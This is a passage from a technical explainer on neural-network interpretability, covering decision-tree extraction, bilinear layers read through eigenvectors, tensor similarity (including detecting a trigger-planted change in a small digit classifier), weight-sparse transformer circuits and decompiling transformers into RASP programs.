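A tree with a perfect score can still lack other desirable properties. On CartPole, a VIPER tree earned the maximum reward. But when Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree would bring the pole to rest upright, they found that neither the tree nor the original network did, because the reward only required that the pole not fall too far. They had to extract another tree from a conventional controller designed for stability.

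Larger trees remain easier for a computer to analyse than for a person to read. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot came within about 4% of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that deep VIPER trees aren't simulatable, meaning a person can't work through their decisions in a reasonable time. Some of the size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. Some networks can't be copied well by any tree of reasonable size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that the policies extracted from them perform poorly.

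## A bilinear network read from its weight tensor

Exact conversion and imitation both start from a network that somebody has already trained. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, instead change the network before training, by replacing its activation function with a multiplication. Each unit of their layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

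g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The outputs are weighted sums of these products, and the layer has no other nonlinearity. The layer is called *bilinear* because the product is linear in each of its two factors. Pearce and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that bilinear layers should be easier to interpret because linear algebra can describe them completely.

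A single bilinear unit can compute exclusive or. If both weighted sums have the weights 1 and −1, the output is

y = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)²

This gives 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

### From weights to patterns

Multiplying out the square gives x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂². These coefficients fit in a matrix with one row and one column for each input:

```
Q = |  1  -1 |
    | -1   1 |
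```

The diagonal holds the coefficients of x₁² and x₂², and the other two entries add up to −2, the coefficient of x₁x₂. In matrix notation, y = xᵀQx, where xᵀ is the list x written as a row. Mathematicians call this a quadratic form.

Every output of a bilinear layer has such a matrix. For a unit with weights w and v,

(w · x)(v · x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

where wvᵀ is the matrix with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. An output is a weighted sum of units, so its matrix is the same weighted sum of the units' matrices. A layer with ten outputs has ten matrices, and stacking them gives a tensor with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. This tensor specifies the layer's whole function. It also covers combinations of outputs. To study what makes a network prefer 3 to 8, for example, one subtracts the matrix for 8 from the matrix for 3.

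Different weights can give the same function here too. The units x₁(x₁ − 2x₂) and x₂ · x₂ also add up to (x₁ − x₂)², but their layer's matrix has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries affects the function. Replacing each entry with their average, which is called *symmetrisation*, gives Q again. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

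The last step is to split Q into patterns. An eigenvector of Q is a list v that Q merely rescales, so that Qv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Q turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), so the eigenvalue is 2, and it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the eigenvalue is 0. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. If each has length 1, then

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

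Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs, and it contributes its eigenvalue times the square of the input's overlap with it. In the exclusive-or layer, the pattern (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0 and contributes nothing. The other pattern, scaled to length 1, is (1, −1)/√2. Its eigenvalue is 2, so it contributes 2 × ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)², which is the whole output. The layer therefore responds only to how much the inputs differ, and a reader can work this out without running the layer on any inputs.

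Sorting eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues ranks them by how strongly the output would respond to an input that matches them perfectly. A highly ranked eigenvector can still have little effect on the output if real inputs barely overlap with it.

Squares also have the drawback that x and −x give the same output. Appending a constant 1 to the input, as in the tensor diagram, fixes this by adding terms with only one input. Pearce and colleagues mostly left out these biases because their networks performed just as well without them.

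### Patterns for digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They computed the matrix for each class, found its eigenvectors and displayed them as pictures. Each picture has regions of positive and negative weight, like the filters of the soft decision tree. But the bilinear network squares the overlap between an image and the picture, so an image that matches only the negative regions counts as much as one that matches only the positive regions. An image that matches both counts for little, because the two cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to exclusive or.

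The leading pattern for most digits showed either a typical example of the digit or a curve specific to it. For the digit 5, the two strongest patterns with positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. Patterns with negative eigenvalues counted against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where the stroke should be. For clothes, the leading patterns detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

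Each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar in networks trained separately. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns at right angles, was between 0.8 and 0.9. The units of ordinary networks are not this similar from one trained network to another.

The patterns can explain single predictions. One network misclassified a 2 as a 7 because the digit's fairly flat top stroke and fairly steep slanted stroke matched the leading pattern for 7 better than the curvier patterns for 2. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, but the network classified it correctly because the negative patterns counted least against 5.

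When the network was trained without precautions against overfitting (learning accidents of the training data), some patterns concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look much more like digits. Pearce and colleagues then used the stray pixels to attack a network trained without noise. They designed a faint mask covering only edge pixels that are blank in over 99% of images, and adding it made the network misread many digits. Because they could design the mask without running the network, its success is good evidence that the patterns describe what the network computes.

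They also tried a puzzle with a known answer, from a contest set by Stephen Casper. A network labels an image "true" if it resembles either one particular picture of a 1 or the photographic negative of that picture, and contestants have to work out this rule. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method doesn't work on the contest's original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They found one dominant eigenvector, and it showed the secret picture. The task suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because the squared overlap with a picture is large for both that picture and its negative.

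Eigenvectors have to be at right angles to each other, so they are less informative when the network's real patterns are not. For example, the output x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² responds to the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the eigenvectors of its matrix are about (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem when many eigenvalues are large, and they don't guarantee that any eigenvector has a single meaning.

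### A negation circuit in a language model

A digit classifier's inputs are pixels and its outputs are digits, but the inputs and outputs of a layer in the middle of a language model have no names. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. With named features for a bilinear layer's inputs and outputs, the tensor shows how strongly each pair of input features affects each output feature.

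The language model was a transformer (the usual architecture for such models) with six layers and 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. In its fourth layer, Pearce and colleagues found an output feature that depends on two kinds of input features. One kind marks negations such as "not" and "never", and the other favours negative words such as "bad". Neither has much effect alone, but together they activate the output feature, which favours words like "good".

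The matrix for this feature has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A pair like this is what one would expect from a layer that computes "and". If a and b are 1 when the two kinds of feature are present and 0 otherwise, then

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

When only one is present, the two squares cancel. When both are present, the second square is 0 and the first gives 1.

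The two eigenvectors account for only part of what the feature does. The value computed from them correlated with the feature's actual activation at 0.66, or 0.76 when the activation was large. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit as a good example.

They did check many other features, in three models with up to 335 million weights. Over the inputs that activated a feature, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for sixteen times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although it only slightly improved the reconstruction of the activations. So the interactions can be computed from the weights alone, but reading them requires features that a second network learned from data.

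### Stacked layers

The output of L stacked bilinear layers contains products of up to 2ᴸ inputs, which means four inputs for two layers and eight for three. The tensor needs an index for each input in a product. For three layers that each take 256 numbers, the tensor for one output would have 256⁸ entries, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (*Bilinear Decomposition*, 2024) considered their approach feasible only for shallow models because the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially.

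Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, represent the large tensor as a tree of small tensors, one kind per layer, and calculate with those instead of writing it out. Their algorithm ranks the directions in each layer by their effect on the whole network's function and removes the weakest. They tried it on a three-layer network that recognises photographed house numbers with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the directions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly.

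Examining each layer separately would not have revealed this. The separate layers seemed to use between 83 and 229 directions that effectively matter, while the analysis of the whole network gave between 2 and 13.

The first two layers were nearly linear. About 90% of their weight, measured by the size of the tensors, was on products with the constant 1, which pass a pattern on unchanged. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors straight back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more complex interactions to be harder to interpret.

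### Comparing two networks as functions

A tensor that depends only on a network's function also gives a way to compare networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define *tensor similarity* as the cosine similarity of two networks' symmetrised tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. For the matrices of the two exclusive-or layers, the cosine similarity is 0.82 before symmetrisation and exactly 1 after. Reordering or rescaling a layer's units doesn't affect the similarity, because it doesn't change the tensor.

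Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also weight the entries so that the score equals the average agreement between the networks' outputs on random inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They calculate this average exactly from the weights, without running the networks. The weighting raises the similarity of (x₁ − x₂)² and (x₁ + x₂)² from 0 to 1/3, because neither is ever negative.

A score of 1 means that the two networks' outputs are the same for every input, up to a positive factor. A score of 0.9 is harder to interpret because it measures agreement on random pixels, and the networks could agree more or less on photographs.

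For stacked layers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise one layer at a time, since symmetrising the full tensor would take too much computation. This method can fail to detect that two networks are equivalent. Suppose one network squares two inputs and then multiplies the squares, while another multiplies the inputs and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0.

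Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gave a one-layer network a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained the network on house numbers, then continued training with some images that had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. Afterwards, the diamond made the network answer 9 in 96% of cases, while accuracy on normal test images was still 81%. They compared saved copies of the network from before and after the backdoor was added. The table shows how much more similar copies from the same period were than copies from different periods, so a higher number means a clearer difference between the two periods.

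| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensors of the whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison gives the clearest signal but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity showed that the network had changed and that the change concerned the digit 9, but not what the trigger looked like, and it needed a clean copy for comparison. A change in the tensor for 9 doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since the same tensor also changed sharply when the experimenters removed all the nines from the training data and again when they put them back.

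In another experiment, a network learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised the training examples and only later became accurate on new ones. Tensor similarity showed that its function kept changing after its accuracy on new examples was perfect. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tracked a small two-layer language model during training. Comparing the outputs or raw weights of copies saved along the way separated only the earliest copies from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct stages.

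### The cost of a bilinear network

All this depends on the network being a polynomial, meaning a sum of products of its inputs. ReLU has a kink at zero, and no polynomial has one, so no tensor of this kind can represent an ordinary ReLU layer on all inputs. Pearce and colleagues note that many leading open language models use a layer called SwiGLU, which looks almost bilinear:

(Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx), where swish(z) = z · σ(z)

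The extra factor σ(z), the same S-shaped function as in the soft decision tree, rules out an exact matrix Q. Developers who want a bilinear model usually have to train a new one.

Bilinear networks tend to perform slightly worse. On the house numbers, Dooms and colleagues' bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. For the children's-story model, Pearce and colleagues found that a SwiGLU version reached the bilinear version's final error with 6% less training. Given equal computing time, the two versions performed almost equally, because each bilinear training step was faster.

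Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested language models with about 500 million weights. Attention between words normally uses softmax, which isn't a polynomial, so he also replaced that step with the product of two attention patterns. The fully polynomial model needed about 4% more data to reach the same error. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers alone made almost no difference, so most of the extra data was needed because of the change to attention. The polynomial models did much worse in an earlier test at a smaller size, which Riggs attributes to settings that other developers had tuned for ordinary attention. His comparison also assumed that both kinds of attention ran equally fast, and the polynomial version had about 10% more weights. He estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

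Swish has a variant, z · σ(βz), that becomes linear when β is 0, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues used it to convert TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually lowering β to 0 during further training. Its error ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training with β unchanged. The gap was still shrinking when they stopped, after far less training than the original model had needed.

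Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, put a mild activation function back into the layer. It shrinks large values of the second weighted sum, turning 1 into about 0.66 and 10 into about 1.67. On clothing images, this raised accuracy from 84.6% to 86.2%, close to SwiGLU's 86.8%. On children's stories, all the layers they tried finished with nearly the same error. The new layer's leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, but they no longer describe the layer exactly because the formula for Q leaves out the shrinking.

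Quadratic forms can also be applied to the activations of an existing model, without changing the model. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Qwen 3.5 in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Among the examples they selected, one quadratic form responded to years and another to words connected with the United States. A third was positive on "for example" and "for instance" and negative on "for" in other contexts. These forms describe what the model represents at one point in its computation, but the layers that produce those activations are still ordinary nonlinear ones, which can't be read from a weight tensor.

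## A sparse transformer read as a graph

One could draw a language model as a computational graph, like the exclusive-or network, but the drawing would need millions of edges, one for each weight. Researchers at OpenAI have trained small language models in which nearly all of these edges are missing, and have drawn some of those that remain.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. This list is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, and each position in the list is a *channel*. The model's layers read from the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a probability for every possible next token.

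Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token from its stream. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score s. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight on token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

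The head averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the current token's stream. The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Its units are usually called neurons.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, every neuron reads from and writes to all 768 channels. The attention and MLP matrices in its 12 layers contain about 85 million weights, each of which is an edge in the model's graph. Superposition makes the graph even harder to read, because it leaves many nodes without a clear label.

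### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with few nonzero weights on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about one weight in 1,000. They also limited activations, but less strictly, keeping about one in four.

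The idea is that a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of channels. Gao and colleagues exempted one component from sparsity, a full table of how strongly each token predicts the next. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

Even a sparse model has far too many edges to read at once, so they looked for the part that handles one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they *pruned* the model by giving every node a switch and searching for settings that minimise

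(error on the task) + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets the price of a node. A node that is switched off doesn't go to zero. It stays fixed at its average activation over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. As with the hard questions in a decision tree, an on-off switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with, so the program uses a smooth stand-in to compute the direction of each update.

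They usually pruned to a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They measured circuit size as the number of edges among the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks.

### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

Python accepts both "hello" and 'hello', but the closing mark must match the opening one. After `print("Circuits`, the model should continue with `")`, and after `print('Circuits` with `')`. Gao and colleagues published the whole circuit for this task, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

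```
opening token: (" or ('
  │
channels 205 and 207
  │
neurons 863 and 2790, first MLP layer
  ├─ channel 985: positive for both marks ─────────── key ────┐
  └─ channel 460: positive for ", negative for ' ──── value ──┤

│

layer 10, attention head 82

│

channel 83 at the last token

│

closing mark
```

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes four steps. First, the embedding marks a single quote in one channel and a double quote in another. Second, the two neurons turn this into channel 985, which detects any quote, and channel 460, which distinguishes the two kinds. Third, an attention head finds the opening quote and copies its kind to the last token. Fourth, the model predicts the matching quote.

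The third step works because the head uses channel 985 as its key and has a constant positive query. Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening quote and 0 at the 20 other tokens. The opening quote has a score of 8 and the others have 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the opening quote receives 2,981/3,001 of the attention, or 99.3%. The head's output is therefore nearly equal to the value at that token, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

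(The count of 12 presumably comes from treating each read from a channel and each write to it as a separate node. The neurons read two channels and write two, the head reads those two and writes one, and the remaining five nodes are the two neurons and the head's query, key and value.)

These nodes still do the task almost perfectly when everything else in the model is fixed at its average. When Gao and colleagues instead removed only the nodes in a task's circuit, the model did much worse on that task.

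The drawing is about as small as the weather tree, but somebody had to work out its labels, for example by looking at the text that activates channel 985 before calling it a quote detector. Gao and colleagues also checked their labels on the whole range of training text, and found that some nodes in the circuit always have the same meaning while others don't. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model. This circuit uses nine of them, so the other 32 may matter for other text.

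### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with `]` or, for a nested list, `]]`. One channel detects open brackets. A head in layer 2 averages this channel over all the tokens so far and writes the result as the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then checks whether the depth is above a threshold.

An average over tokens depends on the list's length as well as its number of open brackets. If the detector gives 1 at every open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1. Two among forty tokens average 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, and it did close long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made the sparse model close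 a flat list with two brackets, as expected from the circuit. These tests are stronger evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because the inputs were unlike the ones used for pruning.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that token and copy the type. This explanation of the circuit is only partial. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues had picked them because they looked simple.

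### Dense models, larger models and bridges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that had the same loss on ordinary code, pruning both for each task. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Part of this gap may come from measuring circuit size by counting edges. Pruning removes nodes, and a dense model has an edge between nearly every pair of connectable nodes that remain, so it would have more edges even with the same number of nodes.

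Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, since the model could choose from more possible connections. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On one common chip, the circuits built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models can't use these circuits well because their nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. In the forum post *Weight-sparse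 transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, small maps that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP step. Training favored accurate predictions when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

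In a test with the quotation task, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, and used a bridge to convert this change into a change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The tests suggest that the two models represent some of the same facts in corresponding places, but they don't show the dense model's own edges.

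### Small circuits can be misleading

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. He measured circuit size by counting nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks, but on the third only some did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but he found several signs that they didn't match what the unpruned models were doing.

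In one task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store" with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes instead of the roughly 10 needed for the real task. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

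In the pruned circuit for the real task, the attention head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, whereas in the original model it focused on the name. The pruned head didn't need to focus on the name because the values it kept were near zero everywhere except at names. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes, including one that responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterwards.

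The clearest failure came from sentences with two names, where the pronoun has to match the first. All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts. Many of the resulting circuits followed this wrong rule and failed whenever both people had the same gender, though the original model was right on 81% of those sentences.

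Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. His results may also overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues' circuits, because he set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average. He later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, though larger ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using averages isn't a perfect test either. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other texts, and their circuits don't fully pass it.

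### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) picked single nonzero weights from MLP layers and asked when each one matters across all kinds of text, whereas pruning starts from a chosen task.

They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and showed those passages to another language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages had in common. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best guess was that the current token is "import" or "from".

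A description of where a weight matters must have high *recovery* and low *inverse*. Recovery is the share of the rise in loss from removing the weight that disappears when the weight is restored only where the description holds, and it must be at least 75%. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else, and it must be at most 25%. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3420. Restoring it only at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.3402, a recovery of 90%. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3419, an inverse of 5%, so the description passes both checks. A description must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions like "always".

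| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.)

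Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The other two differ in more than sparsity, since one was trained on Python code and the other on a broad mixture of text. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the percentages by up to 30 points but left the four models in the same order.

Looking at weights can reveal more than looking at neurons. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

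Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model did not pass reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that most of the parameters in these sparse models have explanations, but they count all the zero weights, which are explained as doing nothing. Some of the failures may be due to the method, because the Python functions only use nearby tokens and mostly can't express a condition such as "inside an open string". A description that passes specifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

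### Attribution graphs for ordinary models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew *attribution graphs* for ordinary dense models, including ones in commercial use. The nodes are units of a transcoder, which the researchers train to replace the model's MLP layers. A transcoder has many more units than those layers but activates only a few at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to name than the model's own neurons. An edge shows how much one feature contributed to another on a particular prompt. For the quotation task, such a graph might have a feature for an opening double quote, with an edge to a feature that favours the closing one.

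Gao and colleagues object that this hides part of the computation. The transcoder approximates an MLP layer's outputs but may compute them differently, so a graph of its features may partly describe the transcoder rather than the original layer. The graphs also don't fully explain attention. They can show that a head copied something from the opening quote, but not why it attended to that token. In the sparse circuit, channel 985 explains this. Later work at Anthropic traced attention scores back to pairs of features, but according to Gao and colleagues the result is seldom a simple circuit, because many heads contribute.

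Each prompt also needs its own attribution graph, because the connections between features are too noisy to read across prompts, whereas the nine edges of the quotation circuit are the same for every string. But attribution graphs work on models that people use, while the sparse circuits come from small models trained for the purpose. Drori also expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his pruned circuits, because the method for simplifying the graphs doesn't directly optimise task performance, but he hasn't tested this.

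A replacement may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a dense model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from learned features, and traces circuits directly through those neurons.

### Splitting dense weights into sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dense model's weights and approximates each matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This adds a layer of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The extra units can help for the same reason that a node for the shared sum made the exclusive-or graph clearer. If a thousand units all used the same sum of a thousand inputs, one intermediate node would replace a million edges with two thousand.

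The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the activations h that the matrix receives in practice, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Finding the best solution is too hard in general, so a program improves A and B in turn. Yan and colleagues then rank the intermediate units by their effect on a task and keep the top ones as a circuit.

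They first replaced one matrix in GPT-2. Their method reached a low error with a few thousand tokens of text, while a transcoder and a method that learns components of the weights needed about a million. At equal fidelity, its circuits had fewer edges on all four tasks. The same held for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. Exact factorisations of the GPT-2 matrix into dense matrices gave larger circuits, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from adding intermediate units.

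Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder because the errors accumulated. Yan and colleagues got a loss of 3.90 at first, and 3.44 after training the nonzero entries further. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training that model, not counting the text GPT-2 was originally trained on. About a third of the weights in each model were nonzero, so neither was nearly as sparse as Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

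People still have to name the intermediate units. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, and four of them seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. Changing the text sample, starting point or limit on nonzero entries can produce different units from the same matrix, and Yan and colleagues advise against treating any one circuit as the true mechanism.

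## A transformer translated into a short program

A circuit drawing shows which parts of a model feed which, but the reader still has to work out what each part does. In a program, every line states an operation, and the same lines apply to inputs of any length. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract such programs from small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way. In programming, decompiling means recovering source code from machine code. The extracted programs come close to the pseudocode that Filan asked for in 2018.

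### A language with a transformer's operations

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language. RASP programs work on sequences with one value for each position in the input, such as the token or its position number (0, 1, 2 and so on). An *element-wise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. *Select* tests pairs of positions and produces a second type of variable, a *selector*, which is a table of the pairs that pass. *Aggregate* then averages, for each position, the values at the positions selected for it. Select and aggregate together do roughly what an attention head does.

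Two lines are enough to reverse a word:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the first letter of "hey", at position 0, length − indices − 1 equals 2, so select picks position 2 and aggregate copies the "y". For position 1, select picks position 1, and for position 2 it picks position 0, so the result is "yeh". If select picks several positions, aggregate averages their values, so 10 and 20 become 15.

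*Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Translating weights back into a program is harder, because ordinary training doesn't keep a program's variables separate. Huang and colleagues tried it because of a conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. They trace this conjecture to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023). But even if a task has a short program, a trained model might not use it.

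### Variables with named entries

Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which weights positions by softmax, as a transformer's attention does. A program starts with two variables, *token* and *pos*. If the vocabulary is a, b and c, *token* represents "b" as the list (0, 1, 0). *pos* represents a position in the same way, with a 1 in that position's place.

The entries keep their names throughout the computation, whereas the channels of a residual stream have no names. For example, averaging *token* over the string "aab" gives (2/3, 1/3, 0), readable as the share of each letter.

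In D-RASP, select uses a matrix A to score a pair of positions:

score = qᵀAk

In this formula, q describes the position that is attending and k the position it might attend to. If both are single tokens, the formula gives the entry of A in the row for one token and the column for the other. Another operation, *project*, uses a matrix to turn a variable into scores for the next token.

### Step one: rewriting the whole model

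At the start, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, E·token + P·pos. An attention head multiplies a query by a key, and both come from sums of this kind. Multiplying out (a + b)(c + d) gives four products, so every first-layer head needs four selectors. If M stands for the head's combined query and key weights, they are:

| Attending position described by | Attended position described by | Matrix | Example of what it can express |
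|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | EᵀME | each "b" attends to earlier "b"s |
| token | position | EᵀMP | a separator attends to the first position |
| position | token | PᵀME | position 10 attends to "a"s |
| position | position | PᵀMP | every position attends to the one before it |

The head adds the four scores, applies softmax and outputs two new variables, the weighted averages of *token* and of *pos*. With H heads, the first layer therefore gives 2 original variables, 2H averages and 1 output from the MLP, which makes 11 variables for four heads. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise operation, five projections and the final prediction.

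Deeper models translate into much longer programs. In the second layer of a four-head model, both the query and the key can draw on any of the 11 variables, so each head needs 11 × 11 = 121 selectors instead of four. Each head also makes an averaged copy of every earlier variable, so the number of variables grows about fivefold with each layer and the number of selectors about 25-fold. Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into separate functions of its inputs where they can, which adds more variables. By their count, a four-head model takes 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four, of which 16 million are selectors in the last layer.

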